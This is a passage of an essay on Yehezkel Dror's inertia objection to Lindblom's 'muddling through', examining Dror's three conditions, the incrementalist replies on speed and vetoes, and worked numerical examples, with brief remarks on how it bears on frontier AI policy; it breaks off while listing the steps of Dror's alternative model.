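# Dror's inertia objection to incremental policymaking and its bearing on advanced AI

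## What Lindblom meant by muddling through

Incrementalism means making policy through small changes to existing policy and correcting them as results come in. In 1964 the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror raised the inertia objection to it. He argued that small corrections are enough only while present results are satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. He added that recommending them when these conditions do not hold strengthens the resistance to change already present in every organisation.

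Dror wrote about public policy in general, but his question has become a practical one for governments dealing with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and scientific analysis, whereas older systems typically did one. "Frontier" is a relative term, so the models it covers change as developers release stronger ones.

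Dror was answering Charles Lindblom's *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959). Lindblom, who taught economics and political science at Yale, defended what officials ordinarily do against what textbooks told them to do. William Shore, who edited the journal *Public Administration Review*, supplied the title, and Lindblom later wrote that it perhaps deserved as much credit as the argument for the attention the article received. *Incrementalism* (2015), a retrospective in the same journal, reported that the article had appeared in more than 40 anthologies and had 8,431 citations on Google Scholar by March 2014. One anthology, *La hechura de las políticas* (1992), by Lowi, Allison and colleagues, also includes Dror's reply.

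### The ideal he thought impossible

Lindblom began with an official who has to make policy on inflation. On the textbook account, the official first lists every relevant value in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, protection of small savings, and prevention of a stock market crash. To do this, the official must find out what the members of society care about and calculate how much of one value is worth how much of another. Next, the official lists every possible policy, from central control without prices or markets to a free market without public controls, and uses the theory of prices to work out what each would do. Finally, the official compares them all systematically and chooses the policy that yields the most value.

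In the rational-comprehensive model, a policymaker ranks all the goals, lists all the options, and chooses the best one after full analysis. Lindblom also called this the "root" method, because whoever follows it starts from fundamentals each time.

Lindblom was criticising a view that others held. *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959) looked for a method common to fields as different as city design, regional development and the control of business cycles, and immediately settled on the usual model of rational choice. The ideal has also survived in administrative rules. Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a commentary on American weapons procurement, describes a Defense Department that wants fixed requirements, a life-cycle cost estimate and a detailed plan for upkeep before a programme passes "Milestone B" and enters full-scale development. According to the commentary,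 officials who reopen those questions later look incompetent, so they do their learning quietly.

Lindblom held that nobody can carry out the model for complex problems, because people lack the intellectual capacity and the information, and time and money are always short. Even with more time and money, agencies could not follow it, since law and politics confine them to a few values and a few options. He drew support from the opposing side, citing Charles Hitch, head of economics at the RAND Corporation, a leading centre for the mathematical analysis of decisions. Hitch wrote that RAND-style models could capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an almost trivial share of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

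Two years later Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, illustrated the point with the US federal budget. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and the printed committee hearings on it to many thousands more. A reader who mastered all of that would still need to know an enormous amount about the government, the economy and the wishes of citizens. Lindblom acknowledged that dividing the work helps, but somebody at the top must still coordinate the parts, subordinates slant what they report upward, and each subdivision develops goals of its own. He thought that with a budget of $70 billion, dividing the work still left thousands of important comparisons that nobody made.

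Citizens and officials disagree about values, and more knowledge would not remove that difficulty. Elections settle little because people who vote for the winning candidate may dislike that candidate's foreign policy, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Officials who rely on their own values still have trouble ranking them when they conflict. Lindblom imagined an official who must rehouse the tenants of buildings due for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants suitable homes, avoid trouble with residents of the areas they move to, and rely on persuasion. Ranking those aims in general terms does not help much, because the value of a little more speed depends on how much speed and goodwill the project already has.

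According to *Incrementalism*, the evidence for this half of the argument, on the limits of individual thinking and on conflict in policymaking, has grown stronger since 1959. The paper is less favourable about Lindblom's remedy, which has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, although its separate techniques thrive in many applied fields, often alongside the optimising methods he had argued against.

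### Successive limited comparisons

In Lindblom's account, officials actually deal with inflation more modestly. An official aims to keep prices level, perhaps with an eye to full employment and one or two other goals, and if pressed would quickly admit to ignoring the rest. The official considers the few policies that come to mind, most of them familiar from past controversies. No available theory is precise enough to rank them, so the official looks at what followed similar small steps in the past. The official then chooses between, for example, steadier prices with some risk of unemployment and less steady prices with a smaller risk. Nobody expects the choice to settle the matter, and officials repeat the process as conditions and aspirations change.

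Lindblom called this procedure successive limited comparisons, or the "branch" method, because it builds outward from the present situation in small steps. He considered it a system in its own right and thought administrators did not need to apologize for using it.

Staying close to present policy reduces the number of options and the work needed on each, because officials need to study only the points on which the options differ. Suppose policies X and Y serve five goals equally well, but X gives somewhat more of a sixth and Y somewhat more of a seventh. The official then only has to decide whether a little more of the sixth goal is worth a little less of the seventh. Lindblom also pointed out that choosing between two similar procedures for the juvenile courts does not require a full theory of how schooling, housing, jobs and policing affect juvenile delinquency. It is enough to compare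 the results of earlier changes in procedure. Whether a change counts as incremental is a matter of degree. In 1979 Lindblom put an adjustment of the central bank's discount rate near the small end of the scale and the abolition of money beyond the large end. He placed the creation of the Federal Reserve between them and considered it just small enough to be incremental.

Under this method, officials choose ends and means together. By choosing one policy over another, an official also decides how much one goal is worth relative to another. Lindblom compared this with buying a car. Buyers compare particular cars, rather than first deciding how much speed, status and good looks matter and then searching for the car with the highest score. Some considerations occur to them only once they see the cars. He expected policymakers to learn about their values in much the same way, by pursuing them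 and living with the results.

Lindblom judged a policy by whether people could agree on it, even if they had not agreed on its goals. His example was wider old-age pensions in the US Congress, which liberals supported to strengthen federal welfare programmes and conservatives supported to reduce union pressure for private pension plans. Asking the two sides to agree on the purpose as well would have started a needless quarrel. Lindblom argued that objectives themselves have no final validity except through agreement, in reply to the complaint that agreement is a poor substitute for checking a policy against its objectives.

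### Why small steps seemed safe

Lindblom expected officials who work this way to be wrong repeatedly, like other policymakers, and to achieve only part of what they hoped. He argued that small steps keep such errors from becoming serious and lasting. Officials can get some idea of what a step will do from the record of similar ones. They never have to predict the outcome of a great leap, which is beyond anyone's knowledge, because they can quickly follow a successful step with another. Each new step lets them test the forecast behind the last. When a step goes wrong, they can often correct it sooner than they could if policy moved in distinct jumps with long gaps between them.

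In that last reason, Lindblom claimed only that officials can "often" remedy an error "fairly quickly", which allows for errors that nobody can undo in time. His appeal to past experience is similarly limited, since it covers only steps that resemble earlier ones.

Lindblom also had a political reason, which was that democracies change their policies almost entirely by small adjustments. The two main American parties agreed on fundamentals and differed over such things as the level of unemployment benefit. They came to accept that government should support the unemployed only gradually, between the early 1930s and the Employment Act of 1946. A proposal far outside the existing range was therefore irrelevant as well as unpredictable. It had no chance of adoption, so officials could leave it out of their analysis without losing a viable option.

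Lindblom expected other agencies and interest groups to take up the goals that an official ignores. In what he called partisan mutual adjustment, these groups pursue their own narrow concerns and coordinate policy by bargaining with, deferring to or reacting to one another, without anyone planning the whole. He argued that almost every interest has a watchdog, and that small policy changes make the watchdog's work easier because others can anticipate them and repair the damage. In his example, the planners of a highway programme give no thought to churches, and years later churchmen who notice too many people out driving on Sundays take up the problem.

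Lindblom conceded that some watchdogs are weak and that one agency may destroy something of value before another can act. He also admitted that the method has no built-in safeguard for all the values at stake, and that it can lead officials to overlook excellent policies merely because earlier steps do not suggest them. Policies made this way "will continue to be as foolish as they are wise". He claimed only that in many circumstances muddling through does better than any other method available for complex problems, and that it certainly does better than a futile attempt to take everything into account. He hoped that administrators who understood what they were doing would know when to extend the method and when to restrict it.

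In a 1958 article, "Policy Analysis", Lindblom had already limited his argument to the United States and other stable, well-established democracies. Dror complained in a footnote to his reply that Lindblom had never followed this restriction through, and that no country of the day, including the United States, was stable enough to fit the analysis.

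## Dror's three conditions and his warning about inertia

Dror makes the complaint about stability throughout *Muddling Through, "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He called the defence of muddling through in Lindblom's article brilliant and found it much closer to how people behave than the rational-comprehensive model, but he thought that officials and scholars had welcomed it too warmly. His warning about inertia needs a different kind of evidence from his three conditions, because the conditions concern the method itself and the warning concerns what happens when administrators read a defence of it.

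### The conditions

Dror began from a point that Lindblom could have accepted. Reliable knowledge comes from the past, so the only safe way to proceed is to continue in the same direction and consider only policies that differ a little from the present one. He described successive limited comparisons as a strategy for making change as safe as possible, and he thought it good advice as long as three things were true at the same time:

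1. Present results are satisfactory, so that small changes bring an acceptable rate of improvement.
2. The nature of the problems does not vary much.
3. The means available for dealing with the problems stay the same.

Each condition supports a different part of Lindblom's reasoning. If results are satisfactory, the existing policy is a sensible starting point. If the problems stay much the same, officials can still use the record of earlier steps to guide the next one. If the means stay the same, officials who look only at options close to present policy are less likely to miss a much better one.

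This is why the conditions have to hold at the same time. An army that won its last war may have satisfactory results and the same borders to defend. But if weapons have changed since then, generals who improve the army a little each year will be preparing it to fight the last war again.

Dror expected the conditions to hold mostly in very stable societies, where he thought routine was often the best policy and small changes were usually optimal. Even there, he wrote, many of the most important problems involve rapid changes in people's aspirations, the issues themselves and the available means.

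Dror was not quite consistent about where muddling through is valid. In the body of the paper he allowed that it may be valid in many areas of policy in a country like the United States, but in a footnote he denied that the United States was stable enough for Lindblom's analysis. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the conditions apply to one policy area at a time. A government could then muddle through on road maintenance but need another method for defence, and the footnote would be an exaggeration. Pal's view in *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) was closer to the footnote. He argued that Lindblom had taken the American political system as his model and assumed a strong consensus on values, and that globalisation and the "culture wars" had since made this assumption untenable.

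### Dror's examples

Two of Dror's examples concern whether existing policies produce satisfactory results. In his view, governments of developing countries that wanted rapid social and economic development could not just make slight adjustments to their former colonial rulers' policies. He also argued that changing values in the United States had made the results of racial segregation unacceptable, so radical change was necessary despite the risk. The segregation example shows that a policy can keep producing the same results and still become unsatisfactory because people have changed the standard by which they judge it.

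Dror's example of a break in the continuity of problems was the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programmes against the Depression of the 1930s. Many of the problems were so new that officials had to depart radically from the past in most areas of policy. He wrote that incremental change is impossible when an issue is new and no earlier policy exists, because there is nothing to adjust.

Lindblom had used public support for the unemployed in the same period as an example of gradual change. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a government can adopt a new programme quickly while the parties take years to agree that it should exist.

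In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni distinguished fundamental decisions, which set a direction, from incremental ones, which prepare for them or carry them out. US defence spending rose from 5 per cent of national product in 1950 to 10.3 per cent in 1951, after the country entered the Korean War, and stayed between 9 and 11.3 per cent from 1954 to 1960. Anyone who studied only the later years would find small adjustments and might conclude that Congress made defence policy incrementally, although the level of spending came from the decision to go to war. This supports Dror's point about the New Deal, because the starting point for a series of small steps may not have been reached by small steps.

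Dror thought military technology gave the best examples of breaks in the continuity of means, but he also gave two civilian ones. New medical knowledge had made new policies on smoking possible, and schools could now use programmed teaching machines, which take a pupil through a lesson automatically. He believed similar cases existed in almost every field where knowledge was advancing.

The smoking example fits less neatly than the others. Research on the dangers of smoking gives officials new grounds for action, but it also shows that results they had tolerated were bad all along. It therefore bears on the condition of satisfactory results at least as much as on the continuity of means. Dror called the conditions interrelated, and he may have had this kind of connection in mind. Teaching machines raise a different difficulty, because a new device gives a school system another option, but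 officials still have to find out whether it is any good.

Dror gave most of these cases only a sentence or two. He did not compare how cautious and radical policies had fared in any of them, so the cases illustrate his conditions but do not test them.

### Satisfactory to whom?

The condition of satisfactory results has two wordings, which give different answers in some important cases. In Margarita Bojalil's Spanish translation of the paper, results must satisfy the policymakers and the social strata that the policy affects. English-language writers often quote it as requiring results that satisfy the policymakers and the social strata on which those policymakers depend.

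Under the "depend" wording, the condition is about political support, so a policy that treats people badly can meet it for as long as those people have no influence over officials. The same policy never meets the condition under the "affected" wording. Segregation, for example, affected Black Americans, but in much of the South officials did not depend on their votes.

Dror's account of segregation makes better sense with "depend". He wrote that changing values had made previously accepted results unacceptable. The people segregation harmed had not been the ones accepting it, so he must have been describing a change among people whose opinion already counted. Similarly, in the colonial example, independence changed who policymakers had to answer to, and results that had suited the colonial power no longer suited anyone who mattered politically.

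The "affected" wording is fairer but harder to apply. Almost every policy leaves somebody dissatisfied, so an official would need a rule for how many people must be dissatisfied, or how badly they must be treated, to rule out small steps, and neither wording includes such a rule.

Later critics pointed out that it matters whose satisfaction counts. Dryzek and Ripley (1988), in *The Ambitions of Policy Design*, cited Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail", in which King criticised white moderates who kept urging Black Americans to be patient. They suggested that people's willingness to accept slow reform may reflect their place in society more than any general dislike of risk. Etzioni made a related point about standards. Incrementalists say that officials can correct a step in the wrong direction, but he argued that the criterion for "wrong" has to come from outside the incremental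 method.

### What follows when a condition fails

Dror wrote that successive limited comparisons are an adequate method only if all three conditions hold at the same time. He was more careful about whether the conditions are sufficient, saying only that small changes are "usually" optimal in a stable society.

Dror was right to be careful, because small steps can go wrong even when all three conditions hold. Dryzek and Ripley gave the example of a government that builds a short stretch of motorway. The new road causes congestion on the roads leading to it, and the government ends up committed to a much larger network, even though results, problems and means may all have been stable when it started. Steps can also be too small to have any effect. Drawing on earlier work by Paul Schulman, Dryzek and Ripley noted that projects like the American space programme need large commitments before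 they produce any results.

Pal identified the assumption behind the motorway example, which is that officials can repair or reverse decisions made in small steps. Incrementalists make this assumption, but theories of path dependency, which explain how early choices restrict later ones, have challenged it. Dror's list omits reversibility. A fuller list would require that officials can undo a step and that the step is large enough to have an effect.

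The conditions are also matters of degree, because words such as "satisfactory" and "acceptable" have no fixed threshold. Taken literally, the Spanish version requires the means to stay constant, which almost no field could satisfy. This is probably an accident of translation, since the argument only needs new means to be uncommon. *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980), by the political scientist Ian Lustick, explicitly treats usefulness as a matter of degree. It sets out four conditions that make disjointed incrementalism, a later name for Lindblom's method, less useful relative to other ways of coping with uncertainty. Dror's conditions are better read the same way, so that the case for small steps weakens as results worsen or as problems and means change faster, with no obvious point at which it fails.

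Someone still has to judge how much has changed. Dryzek and Ripley pointed out that officials need a theory to tell an incremental step from a larger one, although incrementalists recommend small steps because they consider such theories weak. Dror faces a similar difficulty, because an official needs some theory of what causes a problem to tell whether it has changed in nature or only grown.

The weakest part of Dror's argument is the move from a failed condition to radical change. If small steps are adequate only when three conditions hold, the failure of one means that small steps are inadequate, but not that anything else is better. Dror needed a further premise, which he stated in a single sentence: when past policies have undesirable results, it is preferable to accept the risks of a radically new course.

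That depends on how large the risks are. Suppose that present policy is worth −10 on some scale and that a small change would bring it to −8. A radical alternative has an even chance of being worth +10 or −40, so its average value is −15. The small change is the better choice, even though present results are plainly unsatisfactory. If the bad outcome were −20 instead of −40, the average would be −5 and the radical alternative would be better. An official therefore has to know how bad the radical alternative might be, as well as how bad things are already.

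A break in the continuity of problems is even less clearly a reason for boldness. It undermines Lindblom's claim that officials can predict the results of a small step from the record of similar ones. But officials who can no longer predict the results of small steps will usually be worse at predicting those of large ones, and some might reasonably decide to be more cautious. The New Deal example avoids this difficulty only because Dror believed that small steps were unavailable. A change in the available means, by contrast, gives officials a good reason to look at more options, some of which they may then reject.

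So when one of Dror's conditions fails, the case for a wider search is stronger than the case for radical change. His own proposal, which he called a normative optimum model, is consistent with this. In it, officials first decide whether to minimise risk or to innovate, and those who choose to minimise risk still use successive limited comparisons.

Dryzek and Ripley agreed that muddling through has familiar defects when problems are severe, society is changing rapidly and values are shifting. They cited Dror for this, although their summary leaves out his point about new means. But they thought it was a mistake to argue about whether policies should be bold or modest. In their view, policies tend to fail when governments suppress criticism, rely on rigid hierarchies and impose decisions on unwilling people, and these problems can affect modest policies as easily as ambitious ones.

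### Agreement as a test of policy

Dror also objected to Lindblom's view that a good policy is one on which people agree, though he accepted it for stable conditions. When everyone involved has a fairly clear idea of what a policy will do, and their estimates of its chances are roughly accurate, a policy they agree on will usually carry little risk of catastrophe. In those conditions, people can also agree more easily on a particular measure than on abstract goals, as when liberals and conservatives in Congress agreed on old-age pensions.

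When change is large, people have no such knowledge, and their ignorance can lead them to agree on a catastrophic policy. Each party may sincerely support the policy for its own reasons, and all of them may be wrong about its effects. Their agreement then shows only that they share a mistake, or that different mistakes led them to support the same policy.

Dror also thought that when change is large, people agree on goals more easily than on policies, which reverses the usual order. People in a developing country may easily agree to raise the standard of living, or to increase output per head by 2 per cent a year, but find it much harder to agree on how to do it, because they have no common experience of the policies on offer. Lindblom's advice to agree on the policy and leave the goals alone would then steer them towards the harder question.

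Dror pointed to the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, to show that this was not only a problem for developing countries. McNamara's young analysts, the "whiz kids", had examined and rejected decisions that experienced military officials supported. This shows that agreement among experts may not survive scrutiny, but not that the analysts were right, as Dror seems to have assumed. In another footnote he recommended a book on defence economics by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean as a good example of the approach he wanted. Lindblom had cited Hitch, a RAND economist, in support of his own position.

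Dror considered the agreement test especially dangerous because it appeals to a value that democracies cherish. He objected to people agreeing on a policy without knowing what they were agreeing to. Except in familiar and stable areas, he wanted them to examine a policy's consequences first and seek agreement afterwards. Agreement still mattered in his own model, where the test of the best policy is that analysts agree on it after a full and frank discussion.

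The test can also fail in the other direction, when people disagree about a change that is badly needed. Dryzek and Ripley observed that when civil rights became a prominent issue in the 1960s, Americans did not immediately agree even on the nature of the problem, and that this was hardly a reason to wait. Etzioni argued that agreements between competing groups reflect the interests of the strongest, while poor and unorganised people get less than their share. Lindblom later accepted part of this criticism. In 1979 he wrote that many groups compete over the secondary questions that fill the political agenda, though on very unequal terms, but that they hardly compete at all over fundamental questions.

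### The warning about inertia

Dror's other main argument would matter even if every administrator accepted his three conditions. He believed that almost all organisations already keep their search for alternatives to a minimum. Administrators are therefore much more likely to consider too few options than to exhaust themselves listing every option and consequence.

On this view, an impossible ideal can still be useful. Administrators who try to follow the rational-comprehensive model will fall short, but the attempt moves them slightly beyond their routine. Those who read Lindblom learn that their routine is already a respectable method, and they can use his article to justify making no effort. Dror acknowledged the many reservations Lindblom had attached to his argument, but thought they did too little to weaken its effect as "ideological reinforcement" for inertia and against innovation.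 Lindblom's remark that administrators need not apologise for their method is the kind of reassurance that worried Dror.

Dror thought the effect on social scientists was even more dangerous. Policymakers know the incremental options and consult social scientists for new ideas, so a social scientist who suggests only small changes is telling them what they already know.

This is a claim about how people respond to a theory, and Dror produced little evidence for it. He identified no administrators who searched less after reading Lindblom. His main evidence was the article's success, which he attributed partly to its merits and partly to the readiness of administrators and scholars to treat present practice as the standard for the future. But readers may have liked the article simply because it described their work accurately, as Dror thought it did.

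Dror may also have been too generous to the rational-comprehensive model. The Acquisition Talk commentary on American weapons buying suggests that demanding full analysis can also produce rigidity. Dror partly conceded this when he warned that people who see only two models will either attempt the impossible or settle for the status quo.

Five years later, Dror (1969) applied a similar idea to reforms of government itself. *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking* argued that an improvement in how governments make policy has to reach a critical threshold before it affects the system as a whole, and that other parts of the system may cancel out a smaller improvement. He therefore expected only limited benefits from research organisations such as RAND, or from the planning and budgeting methods then in fashion. If he was right, an organisation can make many small improvements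 and still decide much as it did before.

The inertia argument still depends partly on the three conditions. Where results are good and little is changing, an office loses little by considering few alternatives. The harm comes when circumstances change and officials carry on as before because they believe small steps are sound practice everywhere. Lindblom had hoped that administrators who understood their method would know when to limit its use. Dror doubted that they would, since limiting it means more work and more risk for them.

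## The incrementalists' answer that small steps can be fast

Incrementalists distinguish small steps from slow change, which Dror treats as much the same thing in his warning about inertia. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* counts Dror and Etzioni among the critics who confused incrementalism with conservatism. Favouring marginal changes does not commit someone to a particular pace or direction.

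Lindblom's two-page reply to Dror, "Contexts for Change and Strategy" (1964), appeared in the same volume of *Public Administration Review*. He made the argument about speed in a later article for that journal, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), where he also conceded part of what Dror had said about timid thinking.

### Step size times frequency

In the 1979 article, Lindblom distinguished incremental analysis, the method he had described in 1959, from incremental politics, in which a country changes its policies only by small amounts. His critics had conflated the two, and he thought that most of the hostility was directed at the politics.

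He answered that the speed of change equals the size of each step multiplied by how often the steps come. Suppose a legislature passes a reform worth 40 units of change every five years, while an agency changes its rules by 6 units every six months. After five years the agency has moved 60 units and the legislature 40. If the reform were worth 80 units, the legislature would have moved further, so small steps are faster only when they come often enough to make up for their size.

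Lindblom therefore also had to argue that small steps can come much more often than large ones. His reason was that a modest proposal provokes little conflict, and people who lose the vote on it can accept the loss. A drastic proposal stirs up antagonism and may split a legislature so badly that nothing passes. He thought there were almost no circumstances in which governments could take large steps just as often.

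He offered little evidence for this beyond general observation. He did consider authoritarian governments, which sometimes take large steps, such as the Soviet collectivisation of farming and China's Great Leap Forward. He thought nobody could show that the Soviet Union had changed faster overall than the United States, and that it may have changed more slowly, because such governments are also very good at suppressing alternatives.

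Budgeting scholars have gone further in separating the size of a change from the method of making it. *On Change* (1979) defines a budget process as incremental when the yearly change in an appropriation is regular, whatever its size. By that definition, a programme budget that rises by a fifth every year is incremental, even though it doubles in four years. This definition differs from Lindblom's, but the example shows that regular annual increases can produce a large change quite soon.

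The formula also requires the steps to go in the same direction. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* uses "seriality" for the gradual accumulation of small changes into a significant one. Etzioni objected that nothing in the incremental method makes changes accumulate, so they may lead back to where they started or scatter. He quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who compared a society governed like this to a drunk staggering through history. For example, an agency that moves 6 units forward in spring and 6 units back in autumn makes no net progress, despite revising its policy often.

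### Vetoes as the cause of slow policy

Lindblom shared his critics' frustration with American government, which was dealing badly with environmental damage, energy shortages, inflation and unemployment. But he blamed the number of people who could block a decision. The Constitution and congressional procedures create many vetoes, and businesses' property rights create more. Even a firm's ownership of information can obstruct regulators who need it. Governments also rely on businesses to organise much of economic life, so they avoid policies that would weaken businesses' incentives to do so.

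These vetoes make small steps difficult and infrequent, and usually make large ones impossible. Lindblom compared critics who wanted to abolish incremental politics to a man with a headache who notices his head is covered in hair and decides to shave it.

The diagnosis may be right, but it weakens Lindblom's argument about speed. He had shown that small steps could be fast, but by his own account American ones were not. *Lindblom's lament* makes the related criticism that he spent very little time on the possibility of doing nothing. In his formula, doing nothing means a frequency of zero, so the size of the step makes no difference.

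Lindblom also had no confident answer to people who asked how small steps could reduce the vetoes. He saw no prospect of a revolution, and he thought a new constitutional convention would probably produce the same restrictions. Comprehensive programmes, like the energy plan President Carter wanted, require agreement on a long list of specific commitments. Well-informed people know that some items on any list will turn out to be mistakes, so they prefer to take one item at a time and watch what happens. Lindblom concluded that incremental politics, poor as it was, usually offered the best chance of change.

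Lindblom added that reformers could use small steps to smuggle in changes that people would strongly resist if announced in full. Large corporations and big government had made life more bureaucratic in this way, without most citizens debating it. He admitted that this could count as an objection to incremental politics, and that deliberate smuggling raises moral questions. The defence is especially awkward against Dror, who wanted people to examine a policy's consequences before agreeing to it.

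Bold reforms can also be slow to carry out. *Gradual*, a 2023 book defending incremental reform, includes a case study of President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society, the American social programmes of the 1960s. According to a review of the book in Australian Book Review, programmes for children in poverty stalled because officials introduced big changes before they had enough time to build support or test their assumptions about cause and effect. Defenders of gradual reform chose this example, so it cannot show how often large reforms stall. But *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* describes a similar pattern more generally, in which administrators return to small adjustments as public attention and support for strong action fade.

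### Whether an impossible ideal helps

In 1979 Lindblom also rejected Dror's view that an impossible ideal can still be useful. People had always wanted to fly, he wrote, but the ambition became productive only for those who accepted that they could not fly unaided and began to think about artificial wings. Similarly, an analyst who is told only to be complete will still leave most things out, and will do so haphazardly because the instruction doesn't help in deciding what to omit.

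His example was the choice of a site for new housing. An official who claims to derive the site from a complete analysis of the city's growth and its need for land will produce something superficial, and perhaps fraudulent, while one who openly compares a few sites may do better. This is a reasonable reply to Dror, although neither man compared offices that pursued the ideal of complete analysis with offices that had given it up.

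Lindblom conceded that incremental analysis encourages politicians and professors to think about social change in a small, timid and conservative way. He added that cautious politics also encourages cautious analysis, and he called the result something like a vicious circle. This is close to Dror's claim that a defence of muddling through strengthens inertia.

Lindblom's remedy was to keep incremental analysis and add broader thinking, some of it speculative or even utopian. His examples included John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Such books can change how people see a problem, but they contain no comparison of the options an official faces, and Lindblom did not explain how their ideas would come to affect decisions. He also said the valid objection to his method would be that somebody had found a better strategy, and he mentioned Dror and Etzioni as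 people who had looked for one.

### Large changes that nobody understands

Incrementalists had described some limits of their method before Dror wrote. In *A strategy of decision*, Braybrooke and Lindblom (1963) sorted decisions by how much change they bring about and how well the decision-makers understand the consequences.

| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| **Good understanding** | Some technical and administrative decisions, where full analysis is possible | Revolutionary and utopian decisions, for which no method exists |
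| **Poor understanding** | Ordinary incremental politics, where disjointed incrementalism belongs | Wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities, for which nobody has worked out a formal method |

Etzioni cited the book's admission that its strategy does not cover fundamental decisions, such as a declaration of war. He thought it wrong to treat these decisions as exceptions just because they are few.

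The scheme answers only part of Dror's objection. It classifies decisions by how much they would change policy, but two of his three conditions concern how much the problems and the means of dealing with them have already changed. Officials facing an unfamiliar, fast-changing problem can still choose a small step, which the scheme places in the box where incrementalism belongs. Dror would say that these officials can no longer learn enough from the record of earlier steps. Braybrooke and Lindblom could reply that a large step would put the officials in the box where nobody has a reliable method.

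Large changes sometimes work. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, they are more likely to last and be effective when long experience with an issue has produced agreement on values and adequate knowledge. In the table, this experience moves an issue from the bottom row to the top. Gaining it can take many years, which a quickly changing problem may not allow.

### A problem that moves

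The comparison between the agency and the legislature measured only how far policy had moved. Suppose a problem also grows by 1 unit a month, and each revision moves policy by 6 units. If officials revise the policy once a year, the problem grows by 12 units while policy moves 6, so policy falls another 6 units behind every year. If they revise it every six months, policy moves 12 units a year and keeps pace, although it is 6 units behind just before each revision. In this case Lindblom is right, and a critic who concludes from the yearly revisions that only a bold reform will work has overlooked the simpler remedy of taking steps of the same size more often.

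Compound growth is harder for policy to keep up with. Suppose the problem and the policy both start at 6 units, the problem doubles every six months, and officials move policy by 6 units at the end of each six months.

| Months | Problem | Policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 18 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 96 | 30 | 66 |

For the first six months the policy seems to be working perfectly. In the six months after the table ends, the problem grows by another 96 units. To keep the gap from widening, officials would have to make 16 revisions in that time, or about one every 11 days. They could make larger revisions instead, but the size would have to keep doubling, so the steps would soon stop being small.

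A single large reform also fails if it is slow. If a problem doubles every six months, a law that takes two years to pass meets a problem 16 times larger than the one its drafters studied. The drafters could allow for the growth, but only if they forecast it correctly. Even a law that matched the problem on the day it took effect would cover only half of it six months later. A rule that grows with the problem, such as a charge set as a percentage instead of a fixed sum, has a better chance, as does a measure that slows the growth. No real problem doubles for ever, and whether AI capabilities grow in anything like this way is an empirical question.

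### Where the two sides part

In these calculations the problem and the policy move along the same line, so every step in the right direction closes part of the gap. This is another form of Dror's continuity of problems, because the problem may grow but must stay the same kind of problem. If a government keeps tightening its limits on factory smoke after the main danger has become a chemical that the factories release into rivers, tightening those limits twice as often will not reduce that danger.

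In 1979 Lindblom accepted a related objection, that an official who compares only neighbouring options may find the best of them and miss a much better one further away. Suppose five policies, each slightly different from the next, would score 5, 7, 6, 4 and 9. An official who starts at 5 moves to 7 and stops, because the policies on either side are worse. More frequent revisions bring the official to 7 sooner but never to 9. To reach 9, the official must accept worse results for a while. Etzioni gave the example of doctors who let a patient's temperature rise to speed recovery.

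Computer scientists call this procedure local search. Jonathan Bendor, the Stanford political scientist who wrote *Incrementalism*, declared in 1995 that incrementalism would fade away. He revised that view in 2015 because local search was among the techniques still thriving, especially in computer science and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations. Local search works well when a series of small improvements leads to the best option. Otherwise, a programmer can restart the search from several distant points. A computer can do this easily, but a government would have to try several very different policies.

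Each revision in the example also moves policy by 6 units, whether in the first year or the third, which amounts to Dror's continuity of means. If firms learn to avoid a rule, or a new technology makes an inspection method useless, the same revision may move policy by only 2 units. A new instrument might move policy by 20 units, but officials who consider only options close to present policy can easily overlook that instrument.

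Officials also have to learn the result of one step before they take the next. In 1959 Lindblom defended small steps as safe because each one tests the forecast behind the last, and in 1979 he defended them as fast because they can come in quick succession. Officials can have both advantages only if results arrive as quickly as the steps. If they revise a policy every six months but its effects take a year to appear, they must either take each step without knowing whether the last one worked or wait for the results and fall behind.

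Lindblom conceded in a footnote that most incremental politics is weak at monitoring results. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a set of course notes on his article, recommends building measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start. This would help when officials have neglected to check results, but not when the effects are slow to appear. The value of timely feedback also depends on the continuity of problems, since last year's results are a poor guide if the nature of the problem has changed.

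Small steps are also safe only if officials can undo their mistakes. Going back to the previous policy is a remedy only if that policy was tolerable, so Dror's condition of satisfactory results applies. The harm must also stop when officials withdraw the step. Dror does not list this requirement, and it cannot be met once a system has crossed an irreversible threshold. The Utah notes advise officials to keep future options open until they understand the situation better. Taking steps in quick succession can make that harder, because each step may depend on the one before it.

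The argument about speed works best against Dror's condition that results be satisfactory. He asked for an acceptable rate of improvement, and small steps taken faster may provide one even where present policy is bad. The argument is much weaker against his other two conditions, because taking steps more often does not make old experience fit a new problem or restore an instrument that has stopped working. In those cases, Lindblom would expect a large step to be an even worse gamble than a small one, while Dror would search more widely and sometimes take the large step.

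Lindblom and Dror also disagree about why governments are slow. If Lindblom is right, an agency that nobody could veto would still take small steps, but it would take them often. Dror places much of the inertia inside the agency, so on his account removing the vetoes would change little.

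## What Dror proposed instead

If much of the inertia lies inside agencies, a remedy has to change how officials think and choose. Dror worked on such a remedy for more than fifty years. He began in 1964 with a short list of steps for making a single policy. He later turned to the design of whole systems of government, and finally to technologies that he thought could destroy the human species.

### The normative optimum model

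Dror called his 1964 alternative a normative optimum model. "Normative" means that it describes how officials ought to decide. "Optimum" promises less than it seems to, because Dror wanted officials to be more rational than usual and did not expect them to be completely rational. The main steps are these:

1. Clarify values, objectives and the criteria for choosing.
2. Identify options, with a deliberate effort to find new ones in other people's experience and in theory, and to invent some.
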